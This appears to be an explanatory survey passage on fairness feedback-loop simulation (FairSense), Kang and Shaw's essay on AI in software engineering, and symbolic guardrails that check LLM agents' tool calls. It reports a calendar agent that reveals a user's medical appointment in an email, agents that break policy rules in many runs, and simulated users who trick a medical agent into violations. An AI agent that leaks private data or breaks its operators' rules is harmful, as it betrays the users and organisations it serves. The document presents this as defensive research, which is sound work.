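where $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model predicts in the applicant's favour, $A$ is the applicant's group and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap. If more borrowers in $b$ then default, that group's scores fall faster. Rejected applicants may try other lenders, and each credit check lowers their scores further. When they apply again, the bank sees worse scores and rejects more of them. The model itself may not have changed at all.

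FairSense represents this as a loop. The model makes predictions $o$, and a decision-maker turns them into decisions $d$. The decisions move the population from its current state $q$ to a new state $q'$, which the simulation draws at random:

$$q' \sim \mathcal{S}(q, d).$$

The function $\mathcal{S}$ gives the probability of each possible new state. In the lending case, people's credit scores rise or fall by random amounts that depend on the decisions. The system then receives a sample of the new population, and the loop repeats.

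A developer lists the design choices, such as the lending policy, and the uncertain facts about the world, such as how many points a borrower loses by defaulting. Each combination of values is a configuration. A single run of a configuration might be unusual, so FairSense repeats it with new random draws until the margin of error for the average unfairness, at 95% confidence, is below 5% of that average.

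The next step is to find out which choices and facts matter. FairSense fits a regression, an equation that predicts the unfairness $y$ from the values $p_i$ in each configuration:

$$y = \sum_i \beta_i p_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, p_i p_j + \epsilon.$$

The first sum captures the effect of each value alone, and the second captures pairs of values whose effects depend on each other. $\epsilon$ is now whatever the equation does not predict. FairSense ranks the terms by how much of the variation in unfairness each explains. For these rankings, She and colleagues measured unfairness by its largest rise above the starting level during a run.

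In the lending case, the metric was demographic parity between White and Black applicants. The team simulated 768 configurations and collected 6,844 traces. Unfairness rose by 3.2% on average between the first step and the last, but about 17% of the configurations had an average rise of 10% or more. The choice of lending policy explained about 77% of the variance. The policy that maximised the bank's profit was fairer in the long run than one designed to give creditworthy applicants in both groups an equal chance. A likely reason is that borrowers in the simulation lost 16 to 40 points for a default but gained only 8 to 20 for a repayment, so lending to people who can't repay may hurt the group it is meant to help.

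The second case was a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. A patient who gets too little pain relief may visit more doctors, which can raise the risk score and make the next prescription harder to get. The fairness metric, the gap between the average scores of men and women, grew from 0.253% to 2.859%. The type of model explained about 97% of the variance. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, produced much more long-term unfairness than a simple neural network.

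In the third case, a model predicts where crime will happen and the police patrol the 50 places with the highest predictions. Officers find more crime where they patrol, so the model predicts more crime there and they return. The metric measured the difference in policing between districts, based on the number of hotspots predicted in each. The average difference rose from 0.739% to 21.522%. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the hotspots was the strongest factor, accounting for 69% of the variance. The system stayed fairer when police discovered more of these crimes, which suggests sending some patrols outside the hotspots. But police discovered fewer crimes overall in the configurations with the most even policing.

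These percentages measure different things, so the large figure for policing doesn't mean that it was the least fair of the three.

### How far to trust the simulations

All of these results depend on the modelled environment. She and colleagues did not check their simulations against real outcomes. They argue that a full test would mean running every version of a system on real people, which would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they compare their findings with earlier mathematical studies. Liu and colleagues had also found that an equal-opportunity lending policy can cause unfairness later, and Ensign and colleagues had found that predictive policing can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the FairSense team used the same studies to build its simulated environments.

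The team's main reply is that the model needn't be perfectly accurate, because it is meant to find which decisions and facts matter, not to predict exactly what will happen. If nobody knows how much a rejection harms a credit score, the developer can try several possible values. If the results barely change, she can work on something else.

This works well for uncertainty about a number, but less well when the model leaves out a whole mechanism, which is also a weakness of the Alloy models. The rankings also depend on which values are tried. The lending study compared only two policies, and a wider range of penalties for default would probably have reduced the policy's 77% share.

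Sampling reduces the time needed to try more values. With 33 of the 768 lending configurations, chosen to cover every pair of values, FairSense produced a similar ranking in six minutes instead of 2.3 hours. Yining She and colleagues also suggest monitoring a system after launch and correcting the model when new data don't match it. Monitoring could reveal a mechanism missing from the model, but by then the system would already be making decisions about real people.

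## AI in software development and the safety of AI agents

The methods described so far depend on an engineer who works out what a system should do and what could go wrong in its environment. When language models began to write usable code, some commentators predicted that these engineers would soon be out of work. Kang and Mary Shaw, a Carnegie Mellon colleague, replied in October 2024 with the essay "tl;dr: Chill, y'all: AI Will Not Devour SE" (SE is software engineering). Shaw was already writing about software as an engineering discipline in 1990.

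### Why engineers would still be needed

Kang and Shaw's first premise is that writing code is only one part of engineering. Engineers also have to work out what problem the software should solve, trade speed against security, follow company policy and privacy law, and keep the system working for years. Kang and Shaw expected AI to take over much of the routine coding and compared this to earlier changes, each of which removed some jobs and added others. Programmers once wrote instructions for a particular machine, then moved to languages such as Fortran, and later built programs largely from ready-made components.

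The second premise is that requirements and design depend on tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. Customers often can't say what they want from a program until they have used it. Finished code shows the design the engineers chose, but it rarely records the alternatives they rejected or their reasons. A model trained on text therefore has little of this knowledge to learn from. This argument is good against models that only complete text, but weaker against a model that can ask questions. Human engineers don't start out knowing how nurses use an infusion pump either, and find out by talking to them.

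They also point out that software engineering has absorbed radical ideas from AI before. In the 1950s AI researchers introduced linked lists, in which each item also stores the location of the next. Storing these locations used half the memory at a time when 32,000 words was a lot. Programmers were shocked, but they accepted the idea within a few years. AI also produced automatic memory management and exploratory programming, in which people work out what they want by building it. This history shows that the field can adapt, but it is less reassuring about jobs because linked lists didn't do programmers' work for them.

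Finally, engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may retrain it without notice. Sensors also fail, people enter bad data, and online services change without warning. Engineers handle these problems with backups, checks while the program runs, and barriers that stop a fault from spreading. How well backups work depends on whether the parts fail independently. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, both miss only one error in 10,000. If they are copies of one model and miss the same errors, the second catches no additional errors.

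### Fitness for purpose

Kang and Shaw think that software engineering has to change its idea of correctness. A program can meet its specification and still fail, as happened at Warsaw, and a language model doesn't even have a precise specification. Its output should resemble the training data closely enough, but nobody has defined how close that is.

Their alternative is fitness for purpose, which means that software should be good enough for its intended use. How good it must be depends on how bad a failure would be and how closely people oversee the software. Formal proof is worth the effort when failure is serious and oversight is slight. Developers can tolerate a model's mistakes if failure is minor and somebody is watching, such as when it answers routine customer questions and an employee can step in. Between these extremes, developers could combine tests, proofs and human judgement.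 Building codes are another precedent, since they let householders do many jobs themselves but reserve electrical and gas work for licensed professionals.

This is a sensible way to decide where to spend effort, but the degree of oversight can change after launch even if the design doesn't. In a 2024 survey that the essay cites, 66% of developers didn't trust the output of AI tools, which is a good reason to read it carefully. If the tools improve and reviewers start approving everything, the system will have less oversight than its designers planned.

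Kang and Shaw also worry that the purpose may be wrong. A model that accurately reproduces past decisions will reproduce any discrimination in them. Models also learn from a world that they help to shape, which is the kind of feedback loop that FairSense simulates. A similar loop could develop in programming if developers rely too much on AI and stop looking for alternatives. Their code would then become training data for the next model, and software would gradually become more uniform.

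Over-reliance is a security risk too. In one case, a model invented the name of a software package, somebody then created a real package with that name, and many people downloaded it. An attacker could have filled the package with malicious code.

### The essay in late 2026

Kang and Shaw wrote that, for the foreseeable future, developers should treat AI output as suggestions to review. They described an experienced programmer who used Copilot, a coding assistant that typically proposed the next line or two. He accepted half of its suggestions unchanged and found 30% useless.

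AI now does far more than this. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, and each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, and these figures measure programming, the part of the job that the essay expected AI to take over.

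Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Such work involves some of the judgement that Kang and Shaw, in their essay, expected people to keep. They were right that routine code would be automated first, but they underestimated how much other work would be automated within two years. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. People can't read everything that so many agents produce, so much of the oversight has to be automatic.

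The essay's emphasis on requirements has held up better. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), Breaux and Singhal of Carnegie Mellon write that as agents make coding cheaper, engineers spend more of their effort on stating and checking requirements. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) adds that when an AI system works directly from the requirements, a defect in them can spread through everything it generates. A human programmer might have noticed the defect and asked about it, though a good agent might too.

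Kang took up this theme in a keynote at a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 12 April 2026. In *The World, the Machine, and the LLM*, Kang (2026) argued that the focus of software engineering is moving from coding to stating what one wants in ordinary language. He returned to the distinction between requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world, and warned that AI-generated code can contain specifications and assumptions that nobody has stated. He expects working out requirements to become a core skill for software engineers. Afterwards he joined Qinghua Lu, Lina Marsso and Chetan Arora on a panel called "Is Requirements Engineering the New Software Engineering?"

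People without formal training may also need that skill. Kang and Shaw hoped that AI would help "vernacular developers", their term for people such as scientists or accountants who write software for their own work. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to find out whether people with no formal coding experience can direct complex technical work. It described its evidence as early signals.

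Apart from the recommendations on robot security that he co-wrote for CyLab, Kang has no known public statements on AI takeover, alignment or regulation.

The essay also needs a distinction that matters more now than it did in 2024. Kang and Shaw wrote that generative AI's statistical nature doesn't lend itself to formal specification and proof. Yet AI models have since produced very large mathematical proofs that a computer has checked step by step. This is possible because the checker examines the finished proof, and it makes no difference how the model found it. If $M$ is the model, $y$ is one of its outputs and $S$ is a specification, there are two different things to prove:

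$$y \models S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x:\ M(x) \models S.$$

The first means that this output meets the specification, and the second means that the model's output will meet it for every possible input $x$. The essay's doubt still applies to the second, because nobody can write down $S$ for most of what people ask a language model to do. But when a specification exists, a model can write a program along with a proof that the program meets it.

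This could make formal proofs cheap enough to be worthwhile for more ordinary software. Kang and Shaw reserved them for critical systems partly because they were expensive. Someone would still have to check that $S$ was what the client wanted.

### A calendar agent that reveals too much

Checking outputs one at a time is also a way to control an AI agent. Nobody can specify everything the model inside it might do, but ordinary code can inspect each tool call before it takes effect. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), by Doshi, Hong and colleagues including Kang and Christian Kästner, proposes this approach.

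Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment as the reason. As with feature interactions, the harm comes from the combination of tools, even though each tool worked as intended and nobody attacked the system.

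One remedy is a neural guardrail, a second model that checks the agent's inputs or actions. It could check each email for private details. This makes a leak less likely but still possible, since the second model may miss a sensitive appointment title. It may also block harmless messages. Doshi and colleagues prefer a symbolic guardrail, a rule that ordinary code outside the model enforces whenever its condition is met.

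To decide which rules they need, they use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation. STPA looks for harm that arises from interactions between parts, even when no part is broken. For the calendar agent, the analysis goes as follows:

1. List the people affected. They include the user and everyone invited to the events.
2. Ask what each of them values, and turn it into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it. The guests want timely news and could get it late.
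3. Find behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements for them.

Emails about an event must therefore contain only its essential details, unless the user has authorised more, and the agent must promptly tell the other guests about any change.

A program can't enforce "essential" or "promptly", so the next step is to make the requirements precise. The privacy rule becomes that an event's details are private to the people attending it. If $d$ is a detail in an email $e$, the rule is roughly

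$$d \in content(e) \Rightarrow recipient(e) \in attendees(d).$$

Bob is attending the meeting, so he can learn its new time, but he isn't attending the medical appointment. Anything derived from a private detail is at least as private as the original, so the agent can't get around the rule by paraphrasing. The second requirement becomes a rule about the order of actions. After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

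The privacy rule is hard to apply because the agent reads the whole calendar before it writes to Bob, so anything it writes could be based on the appointment. Doshi and colleagues mention a strict policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the events. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, so under this policy it could never notify anyone, which would break the second rule. Their other suggestion, hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, looks more practical.

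The system blocks some actions, requires others, allows some without asking, and refers the doubtful ones to the user. It doesn't ask about every action, though that would be simpler, because people who see constant warnings stop reading them.

The system can apply these rules only if private data are labelled. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues want to make them compulsory. Each tool would need labels showing what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. The system could then block private data from any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user what to do when a label was "unsure". A wrong label would defeat the rule, so the accuracy of the labels is an environmental assumption. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools,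 but it would need some form of certification for other people's.

The team modelled the tools, messages and labels in Alloy and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. The analyser quickly found a leak without the rules and found none with them. With the rules in place, it also found safe runs in which the agent moved an event and emailed the participants, so the rules did not prevent leaks simply by stopping the agent from doing anything. Like all Alloy checks, this one covered only runs up to a chosen length. It was also done on a model of the system, because the team had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's calls.

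### How many rules ordinary code can enforce

One example can't show how often this approach will work. In a larger study, first released in April 2026, members of the same group reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no explicit safety requirements, and in another 24% they gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", so 85% had no requirements precise enough to verify. One benchmark included two tasks that no consistent rule could satisfy, because the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified in one and answer a nearly identical question in the other.

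The team then examined requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the team used language models to write one, partly through an automated version of STPA. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for 88 of those 93 (95%). Before cancelling a ticket, for instance, the program can check that it belongs to the customer who is asking.

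Both of the calendar agent's rules are of the harder kinds, which track where information goes or in what order actions happen. Only five of the 93 requirements needed rules of these kinds, so the calendar example may make symbolic guardrails look more laborious than they usually are, at least for agents like these three.

The researchers next ran the agents with and without guardrails, giving them the full policy in their instructions both times. The table shows how often the agents broke an enforceable rule without guardrails, and how often they completed the task on the first attempt.

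| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to trick the medical agent into breaking a rule, violations rose to 62%. With guardrails the rate was zero in every case, but the guardrails are designed to reject any call that breaks a rule. The team also used the guardrails to count violations, so the count would not reveal an error in a guardrail itself.

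The success rates are more informative because they show that the safety rules didn't make the agents less useful, as many people expect such rules to do. The gains for the car and medical agents were statistically significant, but those for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the gains to the error message a blocked agent gets, which identifies the rule it broke so that it can try something else. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably break fewer rules without guardrails. A company that can't accept even rare violations would still have a reason to use them.

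The other 26% of requirements still need a model's or a person's judgement. Ordinary code can't tell whether an agent's tone is neutral or whether it has made up a fact. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and customers can ask in many ways. Developers could enforce a stricter rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would annoy a customer who had asked for "some money back".

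Some rules also need an expert to write them. The team left out ten enforceable medical requirements because they depended on knowledge such as the right dosage units for each drug. This supports Kang and Shaw's point about the importance of domain knowledge.

Both agent studies favour agents with a narrow job. All five benchmarks whose rules were verifiable and applied across tasks were for such agents. An airline agent has few tools, so its developers can work through what could go wrong with each. A complete list of rules would be very hard to produce for a general assistant that can browse, buy things and write to anyone. Doshi and colleagues accept that using no agent may be the right decision in some high-stakes settings.

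Other researchers are working on richer rules and easier ways to write them. *Soteria* (2026) describes rules about an agent's whole sequence of tool calls. One of them lets an agent cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up the same reservation:

$$\forall c_1 = cancel(x)\ \ \exists c_2 = lookup(x'):\ c_2 \prec c_1 \wedge x = x'.$$

Here $c_2 \prec c_1$ means that the lookup came before the cancellation.

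Few developers can write such formulas, but language models can help. In an experiment in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated a shop's plain-language policies into formal rules. An agent under these rules completed 42% of a set of ordinary retail tasks with no violations, the same result as under handwritten rules. Claude's rules tended to include some unnecessary checks. Claude also had a written policy to start from, which most of the 80 benchmarks don't provide.
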